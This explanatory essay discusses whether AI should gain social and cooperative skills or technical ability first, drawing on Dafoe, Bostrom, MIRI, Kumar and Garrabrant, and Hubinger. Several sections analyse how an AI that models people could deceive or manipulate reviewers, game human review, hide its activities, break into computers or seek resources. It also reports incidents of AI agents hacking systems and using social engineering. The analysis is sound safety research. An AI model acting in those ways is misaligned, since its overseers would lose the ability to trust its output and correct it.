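# Which AI capabilities should come first: cooperative and social skill, or technical ability?

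## What is the choice, and why would the order matter?

A debate in AI safety and AI governance concerns which abilities AI systems should acquire first on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people do. AI has never progressed evenly across abilities. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, about twenty-five years before any program could hold a decent conversation about chess. Most of the debate is about technical abilities, such as mathematics and engineering, and social abilities, such as reading people's intentions, persuading them and bargaining with them.

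In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe described the choice as one between two imagined worlds. Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the first world, AI is far beyond human experts in materials science but only at an amateur's level in cooperation. In the second, it is very good at cooperation but not especially capable in physics or materials science. Dafoe pictures AGI as a corner of a space with many dimensions, one for each ability. Many routes lead to that corner, and the two worlds lie on different routes. The order matters if one world is safer to pass through than the other.

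Dafoe and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, sorted the answers into three camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, represent the technical-first view, that AI should become strong in technical fields while staying socially simple, so that people can manage it more easily. Dafoe and several co-authors hold the cooperation-first view, that developers should build cooperative skill sooner because technical advances will cause disruption that people must handle together. The researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman represent the by-product view, that cooperative skill is very important but will come with general capability and needs no special investment. These attributions are Dafoe's and Wiblin's, and Dafoe added that he could not speak for Yudkowsky and Soares.

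The three views answer slightly different questions. Technical-first is a preference for AI whose technical ability is ahead of its cooperative and social skill, at least for a while. Cooperation-first, as Dafoe states it, is the claim that AI should be more skilled at cooperation, at any given level of general capability, than it would otherwise be. This doesn't require holding back technical abilities such as physics. The by-product view is a forecast, and someone could accept it and still wish it were false.

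### Technical ability, social skill and good manners

Technical ability means skill at mathematics, science, engineering and software. Social skill is the ability to model, predict, communicate with and influence people or other agents, for good or ill. Cooperative skill is the part of social skill that lets agents find and keep arrangements that leave all of them better off.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) divide cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions, and they draw many of their examples from traffic. A self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it. It also needs a way to tell the drivers behind that it is idling because another car is about to pull out. To cross several busy lanes, it may need another driver to make room, and that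 driver may do so only if the car commits to keep moving rather than stay in the gap. Drivers as a group might also benefit from an institution such as a well-designed congestion charge.

The car that wants to cross the lanes faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Because neither can make a binding promise, both betray. Commitment problems arise in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When interests agree completely, agents still have to coordinate, but they have no reason to bluff or break their word.

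A cooperative disposition, by contrast, is a tendency to be helpful or generous. Wiblin objected that the chatbots people use every day already seem very cooperative. Dafoe replied that they are nice, but that they mostly deal with one user at a time, and that niceness shows little about whether they can solve a cooperation problem between parties who want different things.

An example with invented figures shows the gap between an accommodating agent and a skilled one. A bakery's AI agent is buying a tonne of flour from a mill. The flour is worth €600 to the bakery on any weekday. Supplying it costs the mill €490 on a Monday, when its lorries are busy, and €450 on a Thursday. The mill opens at €580 for Monday delivery. An accommodating agent accepts, so the bakery gains €20 and the mill €90. A skilled agent asks what makes the order expensive, learns about the lorries, and offers €545 for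 Thursday. The bakery then gains €55 and the mill €95, so both are better off than under the first deal.

The skilled agent also did not have to be kind. It could have offered €541 for Thursday, which would leave the mill one euro better off than the Monday deal and give the bakery the other €39 of the extra gain. Cooperative skill increases the total gain but does not determine how it is divided. Dafoe therefore wants a bargaining agent to represent the person it acts for faithfully rather than be nice, because nobody will employ an agent that gives away their money out of good nature.

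The introductory post *Cooperative AI* points out that the abilities that help an agent cooperate are the same ones it would need to deceive, manipulate or extort. An agent that can work out what the mill most wants to avoid can offer to prevent it or threaten to cause it.

### From ordering technologies to ordering skills

The idea of choosing an order began with whole technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology is almost impossible to enforce completely, but that people have some power over how fast technologies develop and perhaps over their sequence. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Under this policy, vaccines, antiviral drugs and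 sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should be in place before many states can build the machines.

Bostrom returned to the subject in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he answered the objection that such steering is futile because somebody will eventually build any feasible technology. Even if that is true, he replied, the effects of a technology still depend on when it arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then. He added that scientists who raise this objection rarely call it futile to *increase* their funding. He also argued for a preferred order of arrival, in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, comes before dangerous nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help to contain nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to contain superintelligence. A world that gets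 superintelligence first therefore faces one great risk instead of two in succession.

Bostrom noted that the argument holds only if superintelligence is equally risky whether it arrives early or late. He saw strong reasons to think that the risk would fall over several decades as research on controlling AI advanced. So the choice of order depends on what people would do with the extra time as well as on the asymmetry.

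If every technology, including the protective ones, arrived twice as fast, events would happen sooner but in the same order. Christiano made a similar point in an essay excerpted in the summary *Differential technological development*, arguing that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more enjoyable, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. According to Christiano, differential progress affects the distant future much more than a general speedup does.

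By 2022 the idea had reached innovation policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Dafoe co-wrote, starts from the example of low-emission energy, where governments have tried to bring forward one set of technologies to limit the harm from another. It distinguishes three kinds of technology worth advancing, and Dafoe's interview gives an example of each. The seatbelt is a safety technology, which inventors could in principle have developed before the car. A vaccine developed ahead of an outbreak is a defensive technology. Wind and solar power are substitutes for fossil fuels. The approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and to be able to change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues judge both possible some of the time. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), gave the idea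 that simpler name and again proposed it for AI and synthetic biology.

Others were meanwhile applying the idea to the skills of AI systems. In March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin spoke on differential progress in cooperative AI in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. The foundation's research agenda also includes the question of how far it is possible to develop beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of harmful ones.

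*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023 and again has Dafoe as a co-author, contains the most direct statement that the order of skills may matter. The paper grades AI systems by performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by generality, which is how wide a range of tasks they do that well. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Because the definition says "most" and not "all", two systems at this level can have very different capability profiles, or patterns of strengths and weaknesses. One might be superhuman at chemistry and poor at judging people, and another the reverse.

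Morris and colleagues then remark that the order in which a system acquires its stronger skills may have serious implications for safety. For example, they say that gaining strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. They spend one sentence on this and give no argument, so it is more a suggestion than a finding. The example also doesn't fit neatly with either side of the choice, because ethical reasoning is different from cooperative or social skill. A system could negotiate brilliantly without having sound principles, and vice versa. The example counts against developing dangerous technical knowledge before judgement, but it leaves open whether negotiating skill should come early or late.

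Skills are harder to develop separately than the technologies in Bostrom's original cases. Different laboratories with different budgets make vaccines and biological weapons, so a government can fund one and police the other. A large language model learns about chemistry and human motives from the same text, often in the same training run. Dafoe noted in the interview that the best model for poetry is often also the best for email and history, because what a model learns in one field carries over to others. If learning carries over strongly between science and social understanding, developing social skill first may differ little from developing technical ability first.

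### Two ways for the order to change the risk

Suppose, though, that the routes are distinct and both lead to AI with strong technical and cooperative skills. Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps explain why the order might still matter. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes with a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. A map would make crossing a minefield safer, but, as Bostrom points out, running across it twice as fast would not halve the danger.

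The order of skills can act on both. While AI is strong in only one of the two skills, the world runs some risk of catastrophe each year. Then comes the last stage, when AI becomes strong in both, and the danger of that step depends on how well prepared people are when they reach it. Let *h* be the yearly risk during the lopsided period, *T* the length of that period in years, and *f* the risk in the last stage. If the yearly risks are independent, the total risk *R* is

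*R* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *f*).

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two channels interact. The lopsided period lasts five years on either path. The technical-first path has a yearly risk of 1 per cent during that period, on the assumption that socially simple AI is easier to manage, and a risk of 20 per cent in the last stage. The cooperation-first path has a yearly risk of 2 per cent, but a risk of 10 per cent in the last stage, on the assumption that cooperative AI has helped rival governments agree on precautions. On the technical-first path, the chance of getting through the five years is 0.99^5, or about 0.951. Multiplying by 0.80 for the last stage gives 0.761, so the total risk is about 24 per cent.

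| Path | Yearly risk in the interim | Risk in the last stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical-first | 1% | 20% | 23.9% |
| Cooperation-first | 2% | 10% | 18.6% |
| Cooperation-first, more dangerous interim | 4% | 10% | 26.6% |

Cooperation-first carries less total risk, by about five percentage points. But if persuasive, strategically able AI makes the interim twice as dangerous as first assumed, at 4 per cent a year, the total for cooperation-first rises to nearly 27 per cent and technical-first becomes the safer order. The ranking reverses at a yearly risk of about 3.3 per cent. No one can currently measure that yearly risk to within a percentage point, and reasonable people could put it above or below 3.3 per cent.

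The better order also depends on how long the lopsided period lasts. With the original rates, cooperation-first stays ahead if the period is shorter than about eleven and a half years. Beyond that, the extra yearly risk outweighs the better preparation. If the period lasts only one year, the totals are roughly 21 per cent for technical-first and 12 per cent for cooperation-first, and nearly all of the difference comes from the last stage. Someone who expects a short period should therefore care mostly about preparation, while someone who expects a long one should look more closely at conditions during it. On the by-product view, cooperative skill follows technical ability so closely that *T* is close to zero and there is hardly any technical-first period.

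The invented numbers gave each camp one advantage, but in the real dispute each can claim both. Defenders of technical-first can also claim better preparation, since an AI that is excellent at engineering but very bad at scheming might do much of the research needed to make the last stage safe. Defenders of cooperation-first can also claim the calmer interim, because a flood of new technology without better ways to reach agreement could be more dangerous each year.

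*h* and *f* are probably not independent either. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) warns that AI could overwhelm existing institutions before it surpasses human ability, and that people will need those institutions to manage later risks. A turbulent interim would then do direct harm and also leave governments and courts less able to handle the last stage. That could happen on either path. A sudden run of inventions could exhaust a regulator, and so could a few years in which officials cannot tell whether humans or AIs are lobbying them.

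## Why might AI be safer if it knows science but not people?

The technical-first view rests largely on the assumption that people can manage a socially simple AI more easily. Several researchers, most connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have argued for that assumption. Their arguments concern an AI's human model, its internal representation of how people think, judge or choose, which is more basic than charm or bargaining skill. Without a good human model, an AI can hardly persuade, flatter or outmanoeuvre anyone except by accident.

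### An AI that does not look inside minds

Yudkowsky set out an early version of the idea in the mid-2010s in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. A genie, in Bostrom's vocabulary, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie let it model minds only in ways on an approved list, but it may be superb with materials and machines. For example, it might predict that an operator will press the stop button when an alarm sounds, without representing what the operator believes or fears. The name comes from B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members thought it unscientific to talk about what goes on inside a person's head.

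Yudkowsky hoped that this restriction would reduce several dangers. The AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers, which is much easier if it can predict what they will notice and believe. It might also commit what Bostrom calls mind crime. A model of a person that is detailed enough to predict them well might itself be conscious, so an AI that ran and deleted thousands of such models could do great wrong without anyone outside noticing. Yudkowsky also wanted to make it harder for the AI to improve itself, since an AI that understands minds, including its own, can more easily redesign them.

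The last danger on the page is that an AI that reasons about powerful minds elsewhere in the universe might act on its guesses about them. In a later work of fiction by Yudkowsky, an AI with a simple job begins to suspect that hostile aliens built the box it lives in and will punish it unless it does the job in a way that suits them, so it obeys them even though they may not exist. Most people will find this far-fetched, but an AI that never models other minds cannot be influenced this way.

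Arbital describes two designs for such a genie. One is an AI that is allowed to rewrite itself, but recognises when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about a mind and switches to a crude, permitted kind of model. This requires a test that can examine any computation and certify that it is not a person. The test must have no loopholes, but it must also pass enough harmless computations for programmers to build a working AI out of them. The AI would also have to notice whenever it was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that people partly control, such as the water level below a dam, which depends on the person who opens the sluices.

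In the other design, the AI does not improve itself. Programmers know the algorithm, choose its abilities with care and make it poor at modelling humans from the start. Human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may study it, so leaving "how to manipulate programmers" off the approved list might provide most of the protection. The monitors are the weak point because they have to check each subject by hand, and Yudkowsky imagined an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling subject every second. Neither design looks much like a large language model, whose developers train it on a vast amount of text and find out afterwards what it has learned.

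Yudkowsky acknowledged that the limit is "a very severe restriction". An AI that cannot study minds cannot help much with working out what people value or with understanding other AIs. Its builders would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility, which means getting an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. He also said that some other kind of genie might be easier to build, and that there might be no set of permitted models that is both useful and safe.

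Paul Christiano, whom Dafoe places in the by-product camp, wrote a sceptical comment under the page. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he doubted that they would gain much by it. Christiano argued that if a method keeps an AI under control only until the AI starts thinking about people, it has a deep fault that will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to make ignorance of people the main safeguard. It is a weaker reason not to use ignorance as one safeguard among many, which is how Yudkowsky later used the idea.

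In 2022 he included it in a long list of principles for corrigible AI, written for a collaborative story. In the story, a cautious civilisation has worked out how it would build a limited AI in an emergency. Under "behaviorism", the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". Under "domaining", it should work out only what its task requires and, ideally, think about different fields separately, with most of its searches staying inside one field. This is because many threats come from reasoning across fields. For example, an AI that is designing a molecular tool should not consult its model of the operators at the same time.

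Behaviorism is worded as a flat prohibition, while domaining is worded as an aim. Domaining also demands less, because an AI could have some model of its operators and still satisfy it, as long as it kept that model out of its engineering work. The list also includes bounded tasks, adequate rather than optimal solutions, and off-switches in everything the AI builds. The civilisation in the story hopes that if one safeguard fails, another will hold.

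### Reviewing the work of a system that knows its reviewers

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a more practical case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They asked safety researchers to put more work into approaches that don't use human models, because nearly all the practical proposals of the time relied on them. They did not call for a ban. Their broad definition of human models covers any system that learns to predict what people will approve of, as well as systems that imitate how people think.

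One argument rests on the difference between what people want, on reflection, and the procedures they use to check whether they are getting it, such as approving or rejecting a plan. A model of humans captures those procedures, so an AI that aims to pass the check may drift away from what the check was for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

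Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders are not completely sure that it is safe, so they test it on a made-up city and then on some stranger ones. Each time, the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the builders should go ahead with the real city depends partly on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it could not have aimed at the reviewers' approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it does, the design may look good because the system used its knowledge of the reviewers, and it may be easier to produce a bad design that looks good than to produce a good one.

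Let *g* be the share of designs that are good, *p* the chance that a good design passes review, and *b* the chance that a bad one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a design is good once it has passed is

P(good | pass) = *gp* / (*gp* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 designs for human review. In this invented example, half the designs are good, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about its reviewers, they also pass 10 per cent of the bad ones. In total, 450 good designs and 50 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system knows what reviewers like, they might pass 80 per cent of the bad designs. Then 400 bad designs pass along with the 450 good ones, and the chance that a passing design is good falls to 53 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance before review.

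| System and review | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant of reviewers, one review | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| Ignorant of reviewers, two reviews | 405 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 99% |
| Knows what reviewers like, one review | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 53% |
| Knows what reviewers like, two reviews | 405 of 500 | 320 of 500 | 56% |

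The builders might not notice the problem. Half of the designs pass with the ignorant system and 85 per cent pass with the knowing one, which looks like progress. Extra reviews help very little. A second review raises the share of passed designs that are good only from 53 to 56 per cent, and it would take 19 reviews in a row to get back to 90. Even that assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the system has learned tastes that they share.

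The example sets *g*, the share of designs that are good, at one half for both systems, but a defender of human models could reject that assumption. A transit system is for people, so a designer that understands commuters should produce more good designs to begin with. If bad designs pass review 80 per cent of the time, about 89 per cent of all designs must be good for a passing design to have a 90 per cent chance of being good. Understanding people would therefore have to raise the share of good designs from 50 to 89 per cent to break even. It might do so for some tasks, but the builders would struggle to find out, because review is their main way of telling good designs from bad.

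People would do better to check an AI's work with a test that does not rely on human judgement. A computer can check a formal proof whatever the prover knows about mathematicians, and engineers can test whether a bridge carries its load. Kumar and Garrabrant note that the problem arises because people judge the results themselves and have no independent measure of what they really want. Their argument is therefore weak for mathematics but strong for plans that people have to judge by reading them. They do not measure the effect, and its size depends on how well an AI can learn to please or persuade its judges.

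Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that ignorance of people does not remove the problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers alter the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions that happen to fool the reviewers. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts only once per round of repairs, whereas a system with a human model can aim at approval every time it searches for an answer. They compare the two systems to a student who learns the material and one who learns past exam papers. The second student's score becomes weaker evidence of knowledge of the subject as it rises.

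They also put this point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between a system's output and its reviewers' judgement. But a good designer and a good reviewer will also agree often, because both respond to the quality of the design, and we shouldn't want less of that agreement. The harmful part is any agreement that would remain if the designs were all of equal quality.

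### When a system that knows people goes wrong

The audit argument is about systems that work roughly as their builders intend, but Kumar and Garrabrant also consider systems with bugs. Even if researchers had a complete theory of safe AI, programmers might implement it wrongly, so it matters what a design would do if it differed from the intended one by a mistake or two.

In their toy example, a programmer accidentally changes a plus to a minus in the AI's objective, so the AI pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then try to fail at them, but an AI whose objective contained an accurate account of what people want would know exactly what they least want and try to bring it about. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky similarly advises designers to stay far away from any system that a single flipped sign could turn against its operators' true values.

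According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a system that models people accurately would need only a small change to use that model to manipulate them. A good psychological model would also help an AI infer which mistakes its operators are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. The AI might then use this knowledge to do things they would disapprove of, such as breaking into computers or hiding its activities.

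An outsider can try to influence even an AI with the right values by threatening whatever it cares about. If it cares about people, and its builders have not protected it against extortion, the most effective threat is to hurt people. An extortionist has much less leverage over an AI that cares only about theorems.

These arguments are about the very worst outcomes, and they do not show that an AI ignorant of people is less likely to cause a catastrophe of some kind. An AI that has never learned that people need clean water could poison a river while making a solvent, without knowing that anything was wrong. Knowledge of people allows deliberate cruelty and deception, but it also allows care. How one weighs that risk against that benefit depends on whether one worries more about AIs that turn against people or AIs that are oblivious to their needs.

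Kumar and Garrabrant's two remaining concerns rest on a more speculative premise, that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like. One concern is mind crime, as in Yudkowsky's account. The other is unexpected agents. People plan and pursue goals, so a system that predicts them very well may end up running a planner inside the prediction, with goals that nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk, but only slightly.

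However, keeping an AI ignorant of people has a serious drawback. One of the more promising ways to keep an advanced AI safe is for people to supervise its reasoning as well as its answers, but an AI that receives human judgements on its reasoning will learn about the humans who make them. Designers who insist on ignorance therefore give up much of this supervision, and may lose more safety than they gain. Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that their arguments were decisive. They listed several reasons why it is difficult to avoid human models, including that almost any task people set contains traces of human purposes.

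They did conclude that to the extent that human models are a good idea, they should be made very well, and to the extent that they are a bad idea, it is best not to make them at all. Designers should therefore decide early whether to include them. This fits awkwardly with a plan to build technical ability first and add social skill later, because at some point the AI would have a mediocre human model, good enough to learn what reviewers like but not what they need. The essay argues for building certain systems without human models and gives little guidance on how to add them afterwards.

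### STEM AI

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal closer to a training plan, called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which read what a neural network is computing, to check that it was not representing anything outside those problems. Hubinger's main argument, which draws on Kumar and Garrabrant, is that a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be far less able to trick people.

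Hubinger did not think that the subject matter alone would make the model safe. The best possible solver of scientific problems would probably still come into conflict with people, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. The hope is that a model confined to its sandbox never considers this, but while solving a problem it could create other models that do consider the world outside. Developers would therefore also need to prevent the model from carrying out any goal-directed search of its own, or make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it looks no further than the immediate step. Hubinger expected either condition to be easier to enforce in a model that does not represent humans, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

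Such an AI could be very useful. Hubinger mentions protein folding and nanotechnology, and says the benefits might include cures for major diseases. They might also give the developer a decisive lead over everyone else, which it could use to invest heavily in aligning more general systems, that is, in making their goals match human ones. In this plan, the developer first builds a system that knows only science, then uses the resulting lead to safely build one that knows about people.

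The main gap in STEM AI, which Hubinger also identified, is that it could not help with alignment research. It was the only proposal he reviewed with this problem, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and alignment is about fitting AI to people. The technology it produced might make advanced AI much easier to build without making anyone better at controlling it. He suggested aiming the system at inventions that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain into software), but he was unsure whether this would work.

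This weakens the claim that a technical-first period would leave people better prepared. If a flood of new technology raised the last-stage risk in the earlier example from 20 to 25 per cent, the total risk for the technical-first path would rise from about 24 to about 29 per cent. Even if the interim were perfectly safe, the total would be 25 per cent, still above the original 24. Developing a STEM AI first, even one that is harmless in itself, is therefore worthwhile only if people use the period to get better at alignment by other means.

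### What Yudkowsky and Soares advocate now

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky and Soares had expressed the technical-first view "fairly strongly in the past". Their own writing supports this in part. Yudkowsky proposed the behaviorist genie, and the clearest recent statement of the view is *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) from MIRI, where Soares is president. The note lists fields that MIRI guesses would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would, including human psychology, the prediction of individual people, and the game theory of conflict. These three are close to what Dafoe means by social and strategic skill.

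But the list begins with computer programming, computer science and AI research, which are technical abilities. MIRI fears them because they help an AI to build more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think medicine and physics are less dangerous than software, psychology and strategy, but they do not favour technical ability in general over social skill. An AI that was very good at programming but very bad with people would count as technical-first in Dafoe's scheme, and MIRI would still regard it as one of the more dangerous kinds.

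The note also describes how one might try to build a safer scientific AI. A weak AI would first read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language, because the papers also mention the wider world and reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about human psychology or how to reprogram itself. They would cautiously make it more capable, step by step, and end the project at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks that cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing might arrive before that point.

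MIRI does not expect the restriction to hold forever, because medicine is part of a larger world, and an AI that keeps getting better at it will eventually start to infer the rest. Every ability adds danger, but some add more than others, so a careful team could try to get as much medical ability as possible with the least danger. Keeping the AI ignorant of people and programming would delay the point at which it became a threat, letting developers go further first.

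Someone can prefer this route to another and still think that nobody should take either. MIRI says the best way to run such a project is to shut it down. It calls the plan "extremely dangerous" even in the best case, and says it would trust at most about ten people to run it. It also doesn't want governments to give the job to people picked by Yudkowsky or Soares, because the public would have only their word that the plan was sound. Similarly, Yudkowsky's fictional civilisation works out the theory of a limited AI in advance, in case it ever has to build one in a hurry, but considers it unwise to build one merely as a precaution.

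In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he could write the laws freely, he might make a single exception for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop this exception immediately if it complicated the moratorium at all.

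*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a more detailed version. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetical operations. The largest chip cluster it would leave unmonitored, equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 processors, would need about two years at full theoretical speed to reach that limit. The council of a new international agency could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

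Medical technology fits the technical-first idea well enough, but self-driving vehicles do not, since they need at least a crude model of pedestrians and other drivers. The drafters seem to have chosen their exceptions because the systems have narrow purposes and can be supervised, and they do not require the systems to be ignorant of people. So even the supposed champions of technical-first give the order of skills little place in their proposed policy.

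Nothing suggests that they have softened their views since. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI reports its research scientists' view that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Soares called for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published in September 2026. The next day, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), a review of the year since the book appeared. The incidents they list include AI agents that broke into other companies' systems and an AI that used social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). Soares was still calling for limits on advanced AI at the end of October, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026).

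Yudkowsky and Soares see one possible use for an AI that knows biology and little else. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, they suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might be able to solve the alignment problem, and that carefully targeted biotechnology AI might speed up the enhancement. They are very uncertain whether this would succeed, but much surer that it can't be done during a race to build superintelligence, because even greatly enhanced researchers would probably need years or decades. They would therefore shut down the AI companies first.

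## Can an AI become strong in science without learning about people?

The technical-first view requires an AI that can do advanced science while knowing little about people. Such systems exist for single problems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does something no person can do and contains no model of people. But a system that could do most of science would have to be much broader, and the broadest models today learned about chemistry and human motives from the same text.

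### How much a useful AI has to know

People who doubt that a broad system could stay ignorant of people often start from the guidance any AI needs to do useful work. An AI could do a huge number of different things, and something has to determine which it does. Information theorists measure this guidance in bits. Each bit halves the number of options, so 20 bits are enough to pick one out of 2^20, or 1,048,576. A general preference for plans with few side effects supplies only a few bits, because it rules out the wildest plans but leaves all the ordinary ones. An AI that does what its users really want needs many more bits, and once it has them it knows a lot about its users. If this is right, designers can't make an AI that is both ignorant of people and very useful to them.

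Suppose, to take an invented case, that a city could choose among about a million layouts for its bus network, and that only one of them suits the residents. The engineers write down every requirement they can think of, which supplies 12 of the 20 bits. That leaves 2^8, or 256, layouts that meet the written requirements. An AI that knows nothing about passengers can only submit these one at a time, and it will need about 128 reviews on average to reach the right one. Each review tells it very little. If the chance of approval is *p*, the verdict carries on average

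−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which for *p* = 1/256 comes to about 0.04. An AI that knew that parents with prams avoid stairs, and that nurses on early shifts need a bus at five in the morning, could supply many of the missing bits itself.

An AI needs a model of people when people set the standard of success, as they do for a bus network. In much of science, though, an answer is right if it matches what happens in nature. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein structures from laboratory measurements of real proteins, so it didn't need a model of people.

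Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. Even if an AI mastered theorem proving or building objects atom by atom, they say, someone would still have to work out how to use that ability to bring about a good future. Giving people a very powerful tool with none of their values built in would not obviously do that. People would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't refer to people, or build a system that does this without modelling them. Written objectives are also fragile because people usually leave out something they care about, which is one reason researchers turned to AI that infers what people mean.

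Kumar and Garrabrant find traces of human purposes in almost any task, even abstract puzzles, especially if the designers adapted the puzzles from a problem that matters to people. They add that some human ways of thinking may be worth copying because they work well, but that copying them may also bring in a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

The loss in performance from not learning about people is easiest to see when an AI has to work with them. *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019) describes an experiment at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, using a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. Shah and Carroll asked whether self-play, in which AIs train by playing against themselves, produces good partners for human players. They found that modelling the humans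 was important, and that even a naive model helped significantly. Because the task is social, the result applies more to AI assistants and colleagues than to a system that predicts protein structures.

Christiano objected on Arbital that people would not give up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable method of controlling AI had failed and either a very well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the world itself had become very well coordinated. He saw no reason to work on the idea until researchers ran out of more urgent problems.

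A single developer with a long lead might also manage for a while with an AI that doesn't understand people. But if the developer wanted to use that lead to stop others from building dangerous AI, it would need to forecast how governments, rivals and the public would respond, and the AI couldn't do that without a model of how people behave. People would have to devise the whole strategy themselves, although the AI could provide new technology.

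Christiano's argument assumes that an AI is much less useful if it doesn't know about people, but that depends on the task. AlphaFold is no less useful to biologists for knowing nothing about people. Developers could also adopt a milder policy that doesn't require ignorance, putting more effort into AI for physics and engineering and less into AI for sales and marketing. This would need no new safety technique, and it might slow the growth of social skill without preventing it.

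### Supervisors as a source of knowledge

Human supervision teaches an AI more about people when the supervisors judge its reasoning rather than only its results. Machines can often judge results. For example, a simulator can score a physics prediction without any human involvement. Reasoning is harder to score this way, because nobody has a full standard for good reasoning that doesn't rely on human judgement somewhere. For an AI that does physics, human comments on its reasoning could be the largest single source of information about people. The same comments would add almost nothing for an AI that sells insurance, because it already learns about people from its job.

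Without the comments, a system has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like a long process of trial and selection, and it may end up with methods that people can't follow. Designers are choosing between an AI whose unfamiliar reasoning could hide a fault and an AI that reasons in a familiar way but may know its supervisors well enough to mislead them. It is difficult to say which is worse, which is a reason to put some research into both kinds of system, even for someone who thinks that supervision is the better bet.

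Easier supervision is another argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people, and one that Kumar and Garrabrant's essay did not make. Suppose inspectors can partly read what an AI is computing. If the AI may model people but not manipulate them, the inspectors have to distinguish modelling from manipulation, which look very similar in its computations. Banning all modelling of people should make their job much easier, because they would only have to distinguish computations about people from computations about physics.

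Keeping an AI ignorant of people probably protects them less as the AI gets stronger. A system somewhat better than human scientists that doesn't know what people are like could hardly deceive them. A far more capable system with goals of its own might look for more computing power, discover that people control it, and learn about them very quickly. It may not even need to know that they are human, because an AI with a general concept of an agent could look for ways to influence whoever runs its computer.

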